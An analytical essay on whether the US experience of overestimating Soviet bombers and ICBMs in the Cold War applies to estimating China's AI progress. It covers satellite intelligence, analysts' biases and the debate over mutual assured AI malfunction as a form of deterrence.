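# Where AI breaks the analogy with Cold War weapons intelligence

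## How the United States estimated Soviet weapons, and what there is to estimate about a rival's AI

Weapons intelligence means finding out what arms another country has, how well they perform and how many more it will build. From the late 1940s to 1991, the main target of American weapons intelligence was the Soviet Union, which closed most of its territory to foreigners and treated even ordinary military facts as secrets. US agencies now have a comparable task in artificial intelligence, where they watch China most closely. The Cold War effort left a large declassified record, so historians can compare the agencies' forecasts with what the Soviet Union actually had. The forecasts were often far too high, which is one reason people still argue over what can be learned from the record.

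The US intelligence agencies gave their most formal judgments in National Intelligence Estimates, which set out their joint view on a question and record dissents, usually in footnotes. In the 1950s the CIA drafted them, and the intelligence staffs of the Army, Navy, Air Force and State Department, among others, agreed or objected.

### The estimating chain

For most of the 1950s, nobody in Washington could count Soviet long-range weapons directly. Analysts started from something they could observe, such as a factory, a test flight or a photographed launch site. From that they inferred how well a weapon performed and how fast factories could make it, and then projected a force for a given year. Some kinds of evidence left far more to assumption than others.

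The Soviet Union built its Bison heavy bomber at the Fili plant in Moscow, where American air attachés could watch from outside. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describes how US Air Force Intelligence estimated the plant's output. Analysts took the plant's floor space from German aerial photographs from the Second World War, then worked out an efficient layout and a likely rate of production. They added a learning curve, the American aircraft industry's rule for how output rises as a plant gains experience, and assumed two shifts of workers and, later, a second plant. They arrived at an estimate of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. CIA economists then looked at the tail numbers on photographed aircraft. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29.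 This suggested that the bombers were built in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed, and so that output was about half the Air Force's estimate.

Americans called the feared Soviet lead in these aircraft the bomber gap. Raymond Garthoff, a former US ambassador, writes in Haines and Leggett's *Watching the Bear* that the projections of 1955 to 1957 were for 700 to 800 heavy bombers, rather more than Kaplan's figure. He says the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 tankers. Soviet factories built fewer than 100 Bisons, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

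Test flights gave analysts less evidence. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead between continents, and that autumn it put the first two artificial satellites into orbit. The agencies responded in December with a special estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They believed that four large rockets had flown from the new test range at Tyura Tam in Kazakhstan, first two that were probably missile tests and then the two satellite launchers. They also knew from hundreds of flights of shorter-range missiles at an older range that Soviet engines and crews were good, but the four launches were nearly all the direct evidence they had on the ICBM itself.

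The analysts inferred the rockets' performance from the weight of each satellite, which the Soviet government had announced. A rocket whose first stage had a single engine of 100 tons' thrust could have lifted the lighter satellite. Used as a missile, the same rocket would carry a 2,000-pound warhead 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles. The second satellite weighed 1,120 pounds and needed either a third stage on top of that rocket or a first stage about twice as strong, which would give a missile a range of 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles. Both designs fitted the facts. The agencies chose the stronger first stage, though they conceded that they had no evidence of one, and the Army's intelligence chief dissented in favour of the weaker.

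The analysts had even less evidence about production. They wrote that they did not know which factories served the program and had no direct evidence of preparations to build the missile in quantity. So they worked through an example in which the Soviet Union wanted 500 missiles at 50 launching facilities. Factories might go from the 6 or 7 missiles a month of the development phase to about 40 a month after 10 to 14 months. They might have to build more than 700 in all to cover training, testing and spares. The analysts estimated the cost of four ways of basing such a force, from 2.2 billion dollars for lightly protected sites above ground to 3.5 billion for hardened underground ones, and judged that the Soviet economy could afford any of them.

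The agencies projected that trained Soviet units would probably have up to 10 prototype missiles some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviet Union could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The agencies had chosen 500 arbitrarily as their definition of a "substantial" capability. Their calculation gave a date by which the Soviet Union could reach that number, but it was not evidence that the Soviet Union intended to.

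### The missile gap and CORONA

The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the next full estimate, from August 1958, as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. In it, the agencies moved the date for the first ten Soviet missiles to 1959, for 100 to 1960, and for 500 to 1961 or at the latest 1962. In an important but easily overlooked footnote, they described the two larger numbers as arbitrary measures of capacity that "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". Kaplan writes that the United States expected to have only 24 of its own Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Compared with those plans, a Soviet capacity for 500 looked like a coming Soviet lead, and this supposed lead was the missile gap. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three missiles for every American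 one.

Soviet missile tests led to the first correction of the estimates. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, CIA analysts whose internal history Bird and Bird also reprint, describe a panel of outside experts that advised the agency on Soviet missiles. By November 1958 the panel knew of 10 ICBM tests and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies stopped describing it as a crash effort. They also began counting launchers instead of missiles, since a missile is not a threat until it has a launcher.

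Even with a slower program, the size of the force was uncertain. In August 1960, in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies acknowledged that they could not positively identify any operational launching site outside the test range. They still set out three possible programs, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy preferred the lowest figure, the Director of Central Intelligence the middle one and the Air Force the highest. They all had much the same evidence and filled the gaps with what they called indirect evidence, such as Soviet strategic ideas and general knowledge of Soviet production practices, so their estimates differed mostly because they disagreed about Soviet aims.

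The agencies had no way to prove that missiles were absent. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had photographed the test ranges but not most of the places where missiles might be, and its flights over the Soviet Union ended when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. A photograph showing no missiles in one district proved little, because they could be in the next. CORONA, the first American photographic satellite program, changed this by photographing much more territory. Each satellite exposed film in orbit and returned it to earth in a capsule. The first fully successful flight, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, although the pictures were less sharp.

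By September 1961 the agencies judged they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBM deployment was most likely. They had also learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled installations at the test ranges, so photo-interpreters knew what to look for. Many suspected places turned out to hold no missiles. The agencies identified five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) therefore put the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The lower figure allowed for a few launchers at the test range and perhaps one operational complex. The higher figure allowed for complexes in areas the cameras had not yet covered.

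Other evidence supported the CORONA photographs. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. Evidence from the test range showed that a smaller, second-generation missile was coming, which explained why the Soviets had deployed so few of the cumbersome first one. Parkinson and Potter judge that Penkovskiy's word alone would not have settled the question. The photographs could settle it because they let analysts count.

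They also made the chain much shorter. To forecast mid-1963, the agencies assumed at the low end that the Soviets had 10 launchers in place and six complexes under construction, and would begin two more complexes by the end of 1961. At eight launchers per complex, that made 74 launchers. At the high end they assumed 25 launchers in place, eight complexes under construction and four more to come, which made 121. They published the range as 75 to 125. By Parkinson and Potter's count, the actual number was 91.

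| Estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 (Air Force: 185) | 350–450 (Air Force: 640) |
| August 1960 | about 50 to about 200, depending on the agency | 200, 400 or 700, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50–100 (Army and Navy: "a few"; Air Force: at least 120) | 150–300 (Army and Navy: 100–200; Air Force: 550) |
| September 1961 | 10–25, as of September (Air Force: about 50 in mid-1961) | 75–125 (Air Force: about 250) |
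| Actual | 4 | 91 |

Even the September estimate overstated how many launchers the Soviets had at the time, and the Air Force still dissented from it. But the argument was now about tens of launchers. The satellite flights continued, and by September 1964 CORONA had photographed all 25 Soviet ICBM complexes then in existence, according to Clarence Smith in the volume edited by Haines and Leggett.

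### What an AI program consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which produce text, computer code and other output in response to written instructions. To make one, a developer needs specialised chips, usually many thousands of them in large data centers, and a very large body of data, mostly text and code. It also needs staff who know how to combine the two. In a training run, which can last for months, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output.

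A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which are set during training. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep the file to themselves and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Running a trained model also takes computing power, called inference compute. The amount available limits how many copies can work at once, and often how long each can reason about a problem. The final products include chat applications, coding tools and agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

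| Part of the program | What outsiders can often see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data centers on satellite photographs, trade records, company accounts | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, what the chips in a building are computing |
| Data | General descriptions in papers | The data itself, and how much of it came from a rival's model |
| Staff | Names on papers, career histories | What each team is working on now |
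| Training run | Sometimes its size, after the fact | Failed runs, runs in progress, many of the methods |
| Weights | The whole file, if the developer releases it | The whole file, if it does not |
| Inference compute | Prices, speed, limits on use | How many copies are running, and for whom |
| Products | Behaviour, to anyone with an account | Stronger models that the company has not released |

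Outsiders can see the supplies that go into AI development and the products that come out, but not much in between. They can sometimes calculate part of what they can't see, much as the analysts of 1957 did with satellite weights. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in a training run as six times the number of model weights in use, multiplied by the number of words, or pieces of words, in the training data. A developer that publishes both figures thus reveals roughly how much computing the run took. Analysts usually assess the resulting model's capability separately, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that they can give to any model they can access. The score depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.

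### Who assesses Chinese AI

Several bodies publicly assess rivals' AI. In their March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", as reported in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They credited China with driving AI adoption at scale, and pointed to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

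The Pentagon sends Congress a yearly report on China's military. In the December 2025 report, officials wrote that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the performance gap with the leading American language models, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). They added that the Chinese military has channels for bringing private breakthroughs into its own systems. The progress they described took place in 2024, so the judgment was about a year old when Congress received it, which is a long time in this field.

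These public judgments give a direction and a ranking. None of those quoted here gives a numerical range, such as "10 to 25 launchers", that later evidence could show to be wrong, though classified estimates may. Organizations that test models make more measurable claims. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests American and Chinese models. Outside government, the research institute Epoch AI tracks chips and training runs, the nonprofit METR measures how long a software task a model can complete, and the firm Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmarks on models from both countries. Analysts can use results like these to estimate a capability lag, the time between one side reaching a level of measured performance and the other reaching it.

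Estimating a rival's AI differs from counting Soviet missiles in five ways. AI is software, so a rival may copy an advance within months, for instance by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Private companies build the leading models, and a government may not know what its own country's developers have, let alone a rival's. Developers publish part of their work, so an American analyst can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, whereas in the 1950s no American could examine a Soviet ICBM. A model can have latent capabilities that no test or use has yet revealed, so even its developers may underestimate it. Finally, AI has no deployed force to count, because the same file of weights can run as one copy or many, with nothing like a launcher to show how many are running.

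## The view that Cold War estimating errors can recur with AI

All five differences between AI and missiles lie in AI itself or in the industry that makes it. The people who estimate a rival's AI are in much the same position as their predecessors. They work for governments, have partial evidence, and answer to officials who fear a surprise. Several writers on the Cold War trace its errors mainly to people in that position. If they are right, a change of weapon does not remove the source of the trouble. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

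1. A government never has complete evidence about a rival's weapons, and it has least about the ones the rival has yet to build.
2. Analysts fill the gaps with assumptions about what the rival wants and what its industry can do.
3. They take many of these assumptions from their own side, including its military habits, its fear of being caught unprepared and the interests of its agencies.
4. People bring such habits, fears and interests to any weapon.
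5. The evidence about a rival's AI has gaps too, some of them on the points that matter most.
6. So analysts of a rival's AI can make the same kinds of error.

This leaves open whether they would guess too high or too low. It also depends on whether the American assumptions shaped the Cold War estimates, since analysts might have erred simply because they knew so little.

### Where the assumptions came from

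Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival will choose what one's own side would choose. American planners focused mainly on weapons that could cross an ocean, and they expected Soviet planners to do the same. In February 1960 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for its medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which threatened Europe and Asia rather than the American mainland, but it eventually deployed 709. In 1963, with the number still rising, the agencies admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was lagging. Garthoff gives a simpler explanation in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. American and allied nuclear forces were close to the Soviet Union, so its leaders did not regard Europe as a secondary concern.

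The same habit could also push estimates far too high. In 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, although its air force had never refuelled a plane in flight. It acquired about 70. In The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, the historian Kyle Balzer quotes Lawrence Freedman, a historian of these estimates, who wrote that analysts often used "the American analogue" to settle ambiguous points. Air Force analysts did this when they applied the American aircraft industry's learning curve to a factory in Moscow. An analyst would do it today by assuming that a Chinese company will use its next batch of chips as an American one would.

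Worst-case estimating means assuming a rival will do the most it could. Garthoff writes that intelligence officers thought this prudent, because an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official, gives an example in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In January 1960, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates told a House committee that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that he now had, for the first time, an estimate of what the Soviets would probably do. The missile gap had rested on estimates of theoretical capability.

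A planner may sensibly plan for the worst case, but problems arise when officials read the planner's number as a forecast. Garthoff adds that this planning was less harmless than it looked, because Soviet programs partly responded to American ones. Agencies that exaggerated a threat could therefore help bring it about.

The third cause is institutional. The US Air Force, which was building long-range bombers and missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates of how many the Soviet Union had or would have. Thielmann notes that the Air Force benefited from those estimates, but he thinks firm conclusions about its motive are hard to reach. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, rejected the charge of self-interest in an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. He knew some of the officers and believed they were sincere. In his account, officers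 from Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear striking arm, were professionally convinced that any large country would want a big intercontinental force, so they expected the Soviets to build one as soon as they could.

Stoertz also describes how the agencies interpreted a long pause in Soviet missile tests. The Air Force thought the Soviets were getting ready to deploy, while the CIA thought they had run into difficulty. The Army and Navy saw no clear sign of deployment and decided there probably was none. On this account, the estimates could differ without anyone lying, because each service relied on people who believed in its own weapons, or at least did not believe in another service's, to predict what the Soviets would do.

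### The British comparison

If the assumptions mattered, analysts with the same evidence but different assumptions should have reached different answers. Something close to this happened in Britain. Between 1957 and 1961, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the British government's agreed assessments, estimated the Soviet ICBM program more accurately than the Americans did, even though its raw intelligence was very similar to theirs, if not the same.

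In *Living in the shadow*, a doctoral thesis based largely on declassified British files, O'Daly (2016) describes some of the differences. British analysts generally expected a longer delay between testing a missile and deploying it. By 1959 they believed that Moscow was slowing the ICBM program to free resources for space launches. They admired Soviet rockets but noted that hitting the moon, as a Soviet probe did that September, was much easier than hitting a target thousands of miles away on earth. When Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, the committee observed that he "frequently exaggerates". O'Daly finds no missile-gap "mentality" in Britain, and little sign that the needs of the armed services or industry shaped the assessments.

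The US Army and Navy had also been closer to the truth than the Air Force, but a sceptic could attribute that to luck, because they competed with the Air Force for money and had their own reasons to prefer a low estimate of the Soviet threat. The British are the better comparison because they had no stake in that competition.

British ICBM estimates were still far from perfect. In May 1959 the committee said the Soviet Union might have "hundreds" of ICBMs by 1962. Its later forecast of 85 to 100 for 1963 was very good, but by then both countries had satellite photographs and Penkovskiy's reports, so the forecast's accuracy is weak evidence for the value of British assumptions.

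The committee's estimates of the shorter-range missiles that could reach Britain were poor for most of the period. In early 1958 it concluded that Soviet industry could make as many missiles as the country might need, although it had no evidence of production rates, locations or units. American analysts had reasoned similarly about ICBMs a few weeks earlier. In 1959 the committee inferred from liquid-oxygen wagons in East Germany that Soviet forces there could operate 100 missiles of one type, and it thought the Soviets might have 700 or 800 of them available.

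British analysts also began to assume that Soviet missiles were as accurate as Western ones unless there was evidence to the contrary. This was another case of mirror-imaging, and it affected a decision about Blue Streak, a missile that Britain was developing and planned to keep in underground silos. An attacker needs accurate missiles to destroy a silo. The government cancelled Blue Streak in 1960, partly because of its cost and partly because it feared that a Soviet first strike would destroy the missiles in the ground. O'Daly concludes that the intelligence behind the decision turned out to be inaccurate.

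British analysts did better because their different assumptions about ICBMs happened to fit the Soviet program, not because they were better judges in general. They may also have found it easier to stay calm, since the committee did not expect the Soviets to use ICBMs against Britain. The comparison is good evidence that assumptions drove the estimates, but it is less help to someone who has to choose between assumptions before the facts are known.

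### Bias or bad luck

Ignorance alone ought to produce errors in both directions. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon, in a 2009 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, treated the missile gap as a case of biased overestimation, and later forecasts of Soviet forces also tended to be too high. Garthoff, using an internal CIA review, reports that in estimates made from 1974 to 1986 the agencies overestimated the initial deployment of 10 out of 17 new or modernised weapon systems and underestimated only one. If each miss had been equally likely to fall on either side, at least ten of the eleven would be overestimates only about once in 170 tries. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the case for bias because the misses were not independent. One mistaken belief about Soviet spending could have distorted several forecasts at once.

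In 1964, however, the agencies greatly underestimated the Soviet ICBM force, predicting 400 to 700 missiles by mid-1970. The Air Force dissented, as usual, with a higher figure of 600 to 900. The actual number was 1,371. Garthoff blames an assumption that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a force no larger than America's, and perhaps smaller. Budget interests can explain why the Air Force's figure was higher than the other agencies', but not why it was still too low. Beliefs about what the Soviets wanted better explain both the overestimates and the underestimates, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct for bias by lowering every alarming estimate.

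### From missiles to AI

These habits outlasted the Soviet Union. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea and Iran could each gain the ability to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire it. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise* calls the report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". Claims of gaps have also persisted. Tilden (2026), in *Contriving Imaginary Gaps in Nuclear Deterrence*, disputes a belief among some strategists, officers and lawmakers that the United States is on the wrong side of a "deterrence gap" with Russia and China. But some recent errors about China have been underestimates. In The Washington Times' *China estimate war* (2009), the American commander in the Pacific says China had exceeded most US intelligence estimates of its military capability every year for about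 a decade.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) applies this history to AI most directly. It examines mistaken sprints, in which a country rushes to build a weapon because it wrongly believes that a rival is ahead or close behind. Its two examples are the missile gap and the American atomic bomb project, which many scientists joined for fear of a German bomb, although Germany had decided in June 1942 against a crash program. The writers think the scientists were right to press ahead, given how little they knew in 1942, and do not claim that every sprint is a mistake. They want governments to collect intelligence vigorously and assess it soberly.

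They expect AI to be especially prone to such mistakes because outsiders may find software harder to verify than traditional weapons. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and so lead others to spend heavily pursuing something that may be unachievable. Khrushchev understood the value of such deception. According to Thielmann's article for the Arms Control Association, when Khrushchev's son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

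The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists piece also plays down warnings of an "AI gap" with China because the United States and its allies led in semiconductors, high-impact research and talent. That was a reasonable case against panic in 2022. But chips and researchers are indirect evidence about models, as floor space was about bombers, and three years later the Pentagon reported that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap in language models. In guarding against overestimating a rival, the piece may have relied too much on its own side's lead.

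Sceptics of the comparison can answer that bias matters less when analysts can test the rival's product. Analysts could be wrong about the Soviet ICBM for years, whereas a few days of testing can correct a mistaken view of an open-weight model. This objection is strong for released models, because testing them removes much of the guesswork that made the missile gap possible.

Being able to examine AI models directly helps much less with those that a company has not released or has yet to train. US intelligence agencies had a similar problem once satellites let them count Soviet launchers. From the early 1960s, Garthoff writes, their figures for current Soviet forces were generally accurate, but apart from the ICBM forecasts of the 1960s they went on overestimating future forces. In 1972 they expected a new Soviet heavy bomber in 1978, but they repeatedly put the date off, and the first few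 arrived in 1988. By 1982 CIA analysts had noticed that each projected weapon program looked plausible alone, but that all of them together would have required a massive and unlikely rise in Soviet spending. They could not tell which programs to cut from the forecast. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem, but the estimate went out without it. Every year the agencies quietly lowered the old forecasts that had proved too high and generally left the new ones alone.

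Analysts must therefore still judge how far a Chinese company's best private model is ahead of its best public one. One analyst may assume the company is holding back something much stronger, because an American company would. Another may assume it releases the best it has, because it wants users and prestige. They could run the same tests on the same downloaded model, agree on every score, and still give their governments very different estimates.

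## The view that AI cannot be estimated the way weapons were

Critics of the Cold War comparison think that better analysts could not solve the problem of estimating a rival's strength in AI. CORONA's satellite photographs eventually revealed how many launchers the Soviets had, but strength in AI may not be a single quantity, and there may never be a comparable way to observe it. No single critic makes the whole argument, but together they give reasons to think that inferring performance from observation, and military force from performance, is less reliable for AI than it was for missiles.

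### Three weaker steps

Analysts in the 1950s had few observations, but they were of the weapons themselves. A long-range missile has to fly before its owners can rely on it, and a missile launch site has few other uses. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that AI has no such visible indicators. Progress lies in datasets, private code and private computing clusters, and a developer can copy code, conceal it or disclose only part of it. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) write that inspectors can detect the tiniest traces of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, whereas AI is essentially software. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists,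 add that outsiders can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border.

Outsiders can see large data centers, but they can estimate only roughly how much computing a company can do from the buildings. A model's abilities are harder to infer from chips than a rocket's thrust is from the weight of the satellite it carries. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that better algorithms, model designs and management of resources can also greatly improve performance. Two companies with identical data centers could therefore have very different models.

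Estimating national strength from a model's abilities is probably the hardest step. Analysts know roughly what a warhead does, but AI has uses in almost every part of an economy and an army, so its effect depends on how well people use it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect that armed forces could convert civilian AI systems to military use in hours rather than months. Even an accurate peacetime count of a rival's military AI could therefore be a poor guide to what the rival would have in a war.

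James Lewis, in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that earlier arms races had simple measures. Counting battleships, missiles or bombs showed who was ahead, though not whether the leader could use them well. He argues that AI has so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". Lewis is right that the Cold War had better units, but agreeing on a unit was not enough. In 1960 the agencies all counted launchers and still disagreed widely, and the counts became useful only once satellites could supply the number. Lewis prefers to measure success in AI by company revenue and market share, which suit a commercial contest better than a military estimate.

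Errors multiply because each step starts from the result of the one before. Suppose an analyst is typically wrong by a factor of two about each of three things: a rival's usable computing power, how much capability its developers get from that power, and how much the capability adds to military strength. If all three errors run in the same direction, the final figure is wrong by a factor of eight. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of about 3.3. By comparison, the September 1961 forecast for Soviet launchers ranged from 75 to 125, a factor of less than 1.7. The AI figures are illustrative, and the third is optimistic because there is no agreed unit for AI's contribution to military strength. An analyst who can test the rival's model avoids the first two errors but still faces the third.

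### Controlling AI and estimating it

Most of these writers are discussing control, not intelligence. Afina and Lewis, Klyman and Piliero, and Horowitz and Kahn were responding to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. They ask whether governments could limit who builds AI and verify that others keep their promises. Estimating is a different task, because a government may want to know what a rival has even if it can do nothing about it. The United States, for example, learned to count Soviet missiles without having any control over them.

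Vaynman and Volpe's account suggests that AI could be hard to inspect under an arms control agreement but still possible to estimate. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors could not check one without exposing secrets about the other. Yet they assume that other companies and governments will be able to see major breakthroughs fairly well, since private firms lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to publicise their work. They also warn that a visible commercial industry could hide military uses. Intelligence agencies, unlike inspectors, do not need the other side's consent to gather information.

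| Claim about AI | If the aim is control | If the aim is an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It needs no material as scarce as plutonium | Suppliers cannot shut a country out for good | Chips are still physical goods, so analysts can track some of them |
| Anyone can copy a model once its developer releases it | Nobody can take it back | Analysts can download it and test it |
| Civilian and military uses look alike | Inspections would expose unrelated secrets | Analysts can judge general ability more easily than military use |
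| Many private companies develop it | Governments have many parties to restrain | Agencies have many parties to watch |
| Its value rises by degrees | There is no obvious threshold to ban | Analysts need a scale, and a yes or no will not do |

Some of the contrasts also look weaker if we compare estimating AI with estimating missiles instead of with inspecting nuclear sites. Inspectors enter a site with its owner's permission and look for a material with a unique signature, and the missile analysts of 1957 had neither advantage. Horowitz and Kahn say that AI's strategic value is continuous, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position. But they also class aircraft carriers and machine guns as continuous, and agencies have long estimated weapons of that sort, even though continuous value makes an estimate harder to state.

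### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

One proposal for managing the AI race does depend on estimates. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

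The proposal starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that had it alone might quickly develop weapons no other state could defend against. Its rivals would therefore try to stop it from building superintelligence, perhaps with cyberattacks on its data centers or, in the extreme case, missile strikes. If every state expected this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

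Deterrence by sabotage requires a state to notice a rival's progress, which Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue is much harder than noticing a nuclear attack. A developer might hide its data centers, and even if it worked in the open, outsiders might misjudge what its models could do. There is also no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, because a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Analysts would also have to estimate something that does not yet exist, the kind of estimate Cold War agencies did worst.

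Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why states will probably not be able to observe AI progress well enough. One is that computing power, chips and data centers, the obvious things to watch, are poor proxies for progress. New algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from less data also matter, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when its R1 model surprised Washington in January 2025. Another is that progress may come in bursts. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scenario in which the leap to superintelligence takes minutes, hours or days, which is too little time for any agency to detect it, interpret it and respond.

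Arnold's third reason is that the work goes on in many places. By his count, at least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and there are more in allied countries. His last reason is that spying on a laboratory's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its methods. A CORONA photograph of a launch site did not help anyone build a missile, but an agent who can read a laboratory's research notes may learn both how far it has got and how to catch up. The laboratory's government therefore has good reason to treat any such spying as theft.

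Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. In his false positive, American agencies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States carries out its sabotage plans, China retaliates and the conflict escalates. In his false negative, the agencies miss a powerful new model architecture, so the United States does nothing and China reaches superintelligence first.

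Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely. Suppose leaders are confident that sabotage would work, and think a rival's dominance would be ten times as bad as the conflict that sabotage would start. They then have reason to strike whenever they see more than a one-in-ten chance that the rival is close to dominance. Near that threshold, about nine strikes in ten would hit a rival that was not close. Worst-case estimates of weapons follow the same logic, but they lead to larger defence budgets rather than an attack.

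The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to look weaker than they are, whereas Khrushchev wanted to look stronger. Arnold expects a state that feared sabotage to spread false information for this purpose. Analysts who had learned from the missile gap to distrust alarming claims would be badly prepared for such deception.

### The defence of the proposal

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer Arnold by name. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not their proposal. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, and that the proposal would give them clearer warnings, graduated responses and, in time, inspections. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but they concede much of what Arnold says about whether states can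 estimate a rival's progress.

Their other replies bear more directly on estimating. Frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to get in. Under most projections, a rival would have months or years to react. They also name an activity to watch for, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own rather than helping human researchers. They call this an intelligence recursion.

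The points about hardware and time are sound, and they count against the idea of a superintelligence appearing overnight from nowhere. Recursion, in which AI does the AI research, is less useful as a warning sign. Heat and floor area can show that a building is full of working chips, but not whether those chips are running AI that serves customers, helps human researchers or does the research itself. Laboratories may also hand over research to AI gradually, so that the recursion has no clear starting date. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a clearly communicated red line as one of the conditions for deterrence and finds that the current proposal falls short of those conditions.

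Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. But vagueness helps the state making the threat much more than it helps that state's analysts, who must eventually tell their leaders whether the rival has crossed the line.

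Lax security may not last either. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), though otherwise fairly favourable to deterrence, warns that this would be dangerously unstable. Better security would also keep out many of the spies the estimates depend on.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney is more hopeful than Arnold about observation. Delaney considers China watching the United States. China has capable spies, American companies probably cannot keep them out, and progress has been fairly steady so far. China may miss the final advance if it is very fast, and the United States may never gain a decisive lead if it is very slow. If the advance falls between these extremes and takes months or years, China probably has time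 to notice.

Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to strip it of power. If it does, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence. They are one person's judgments, but most of the doubt is about what the two governments would do rather than what they could see.

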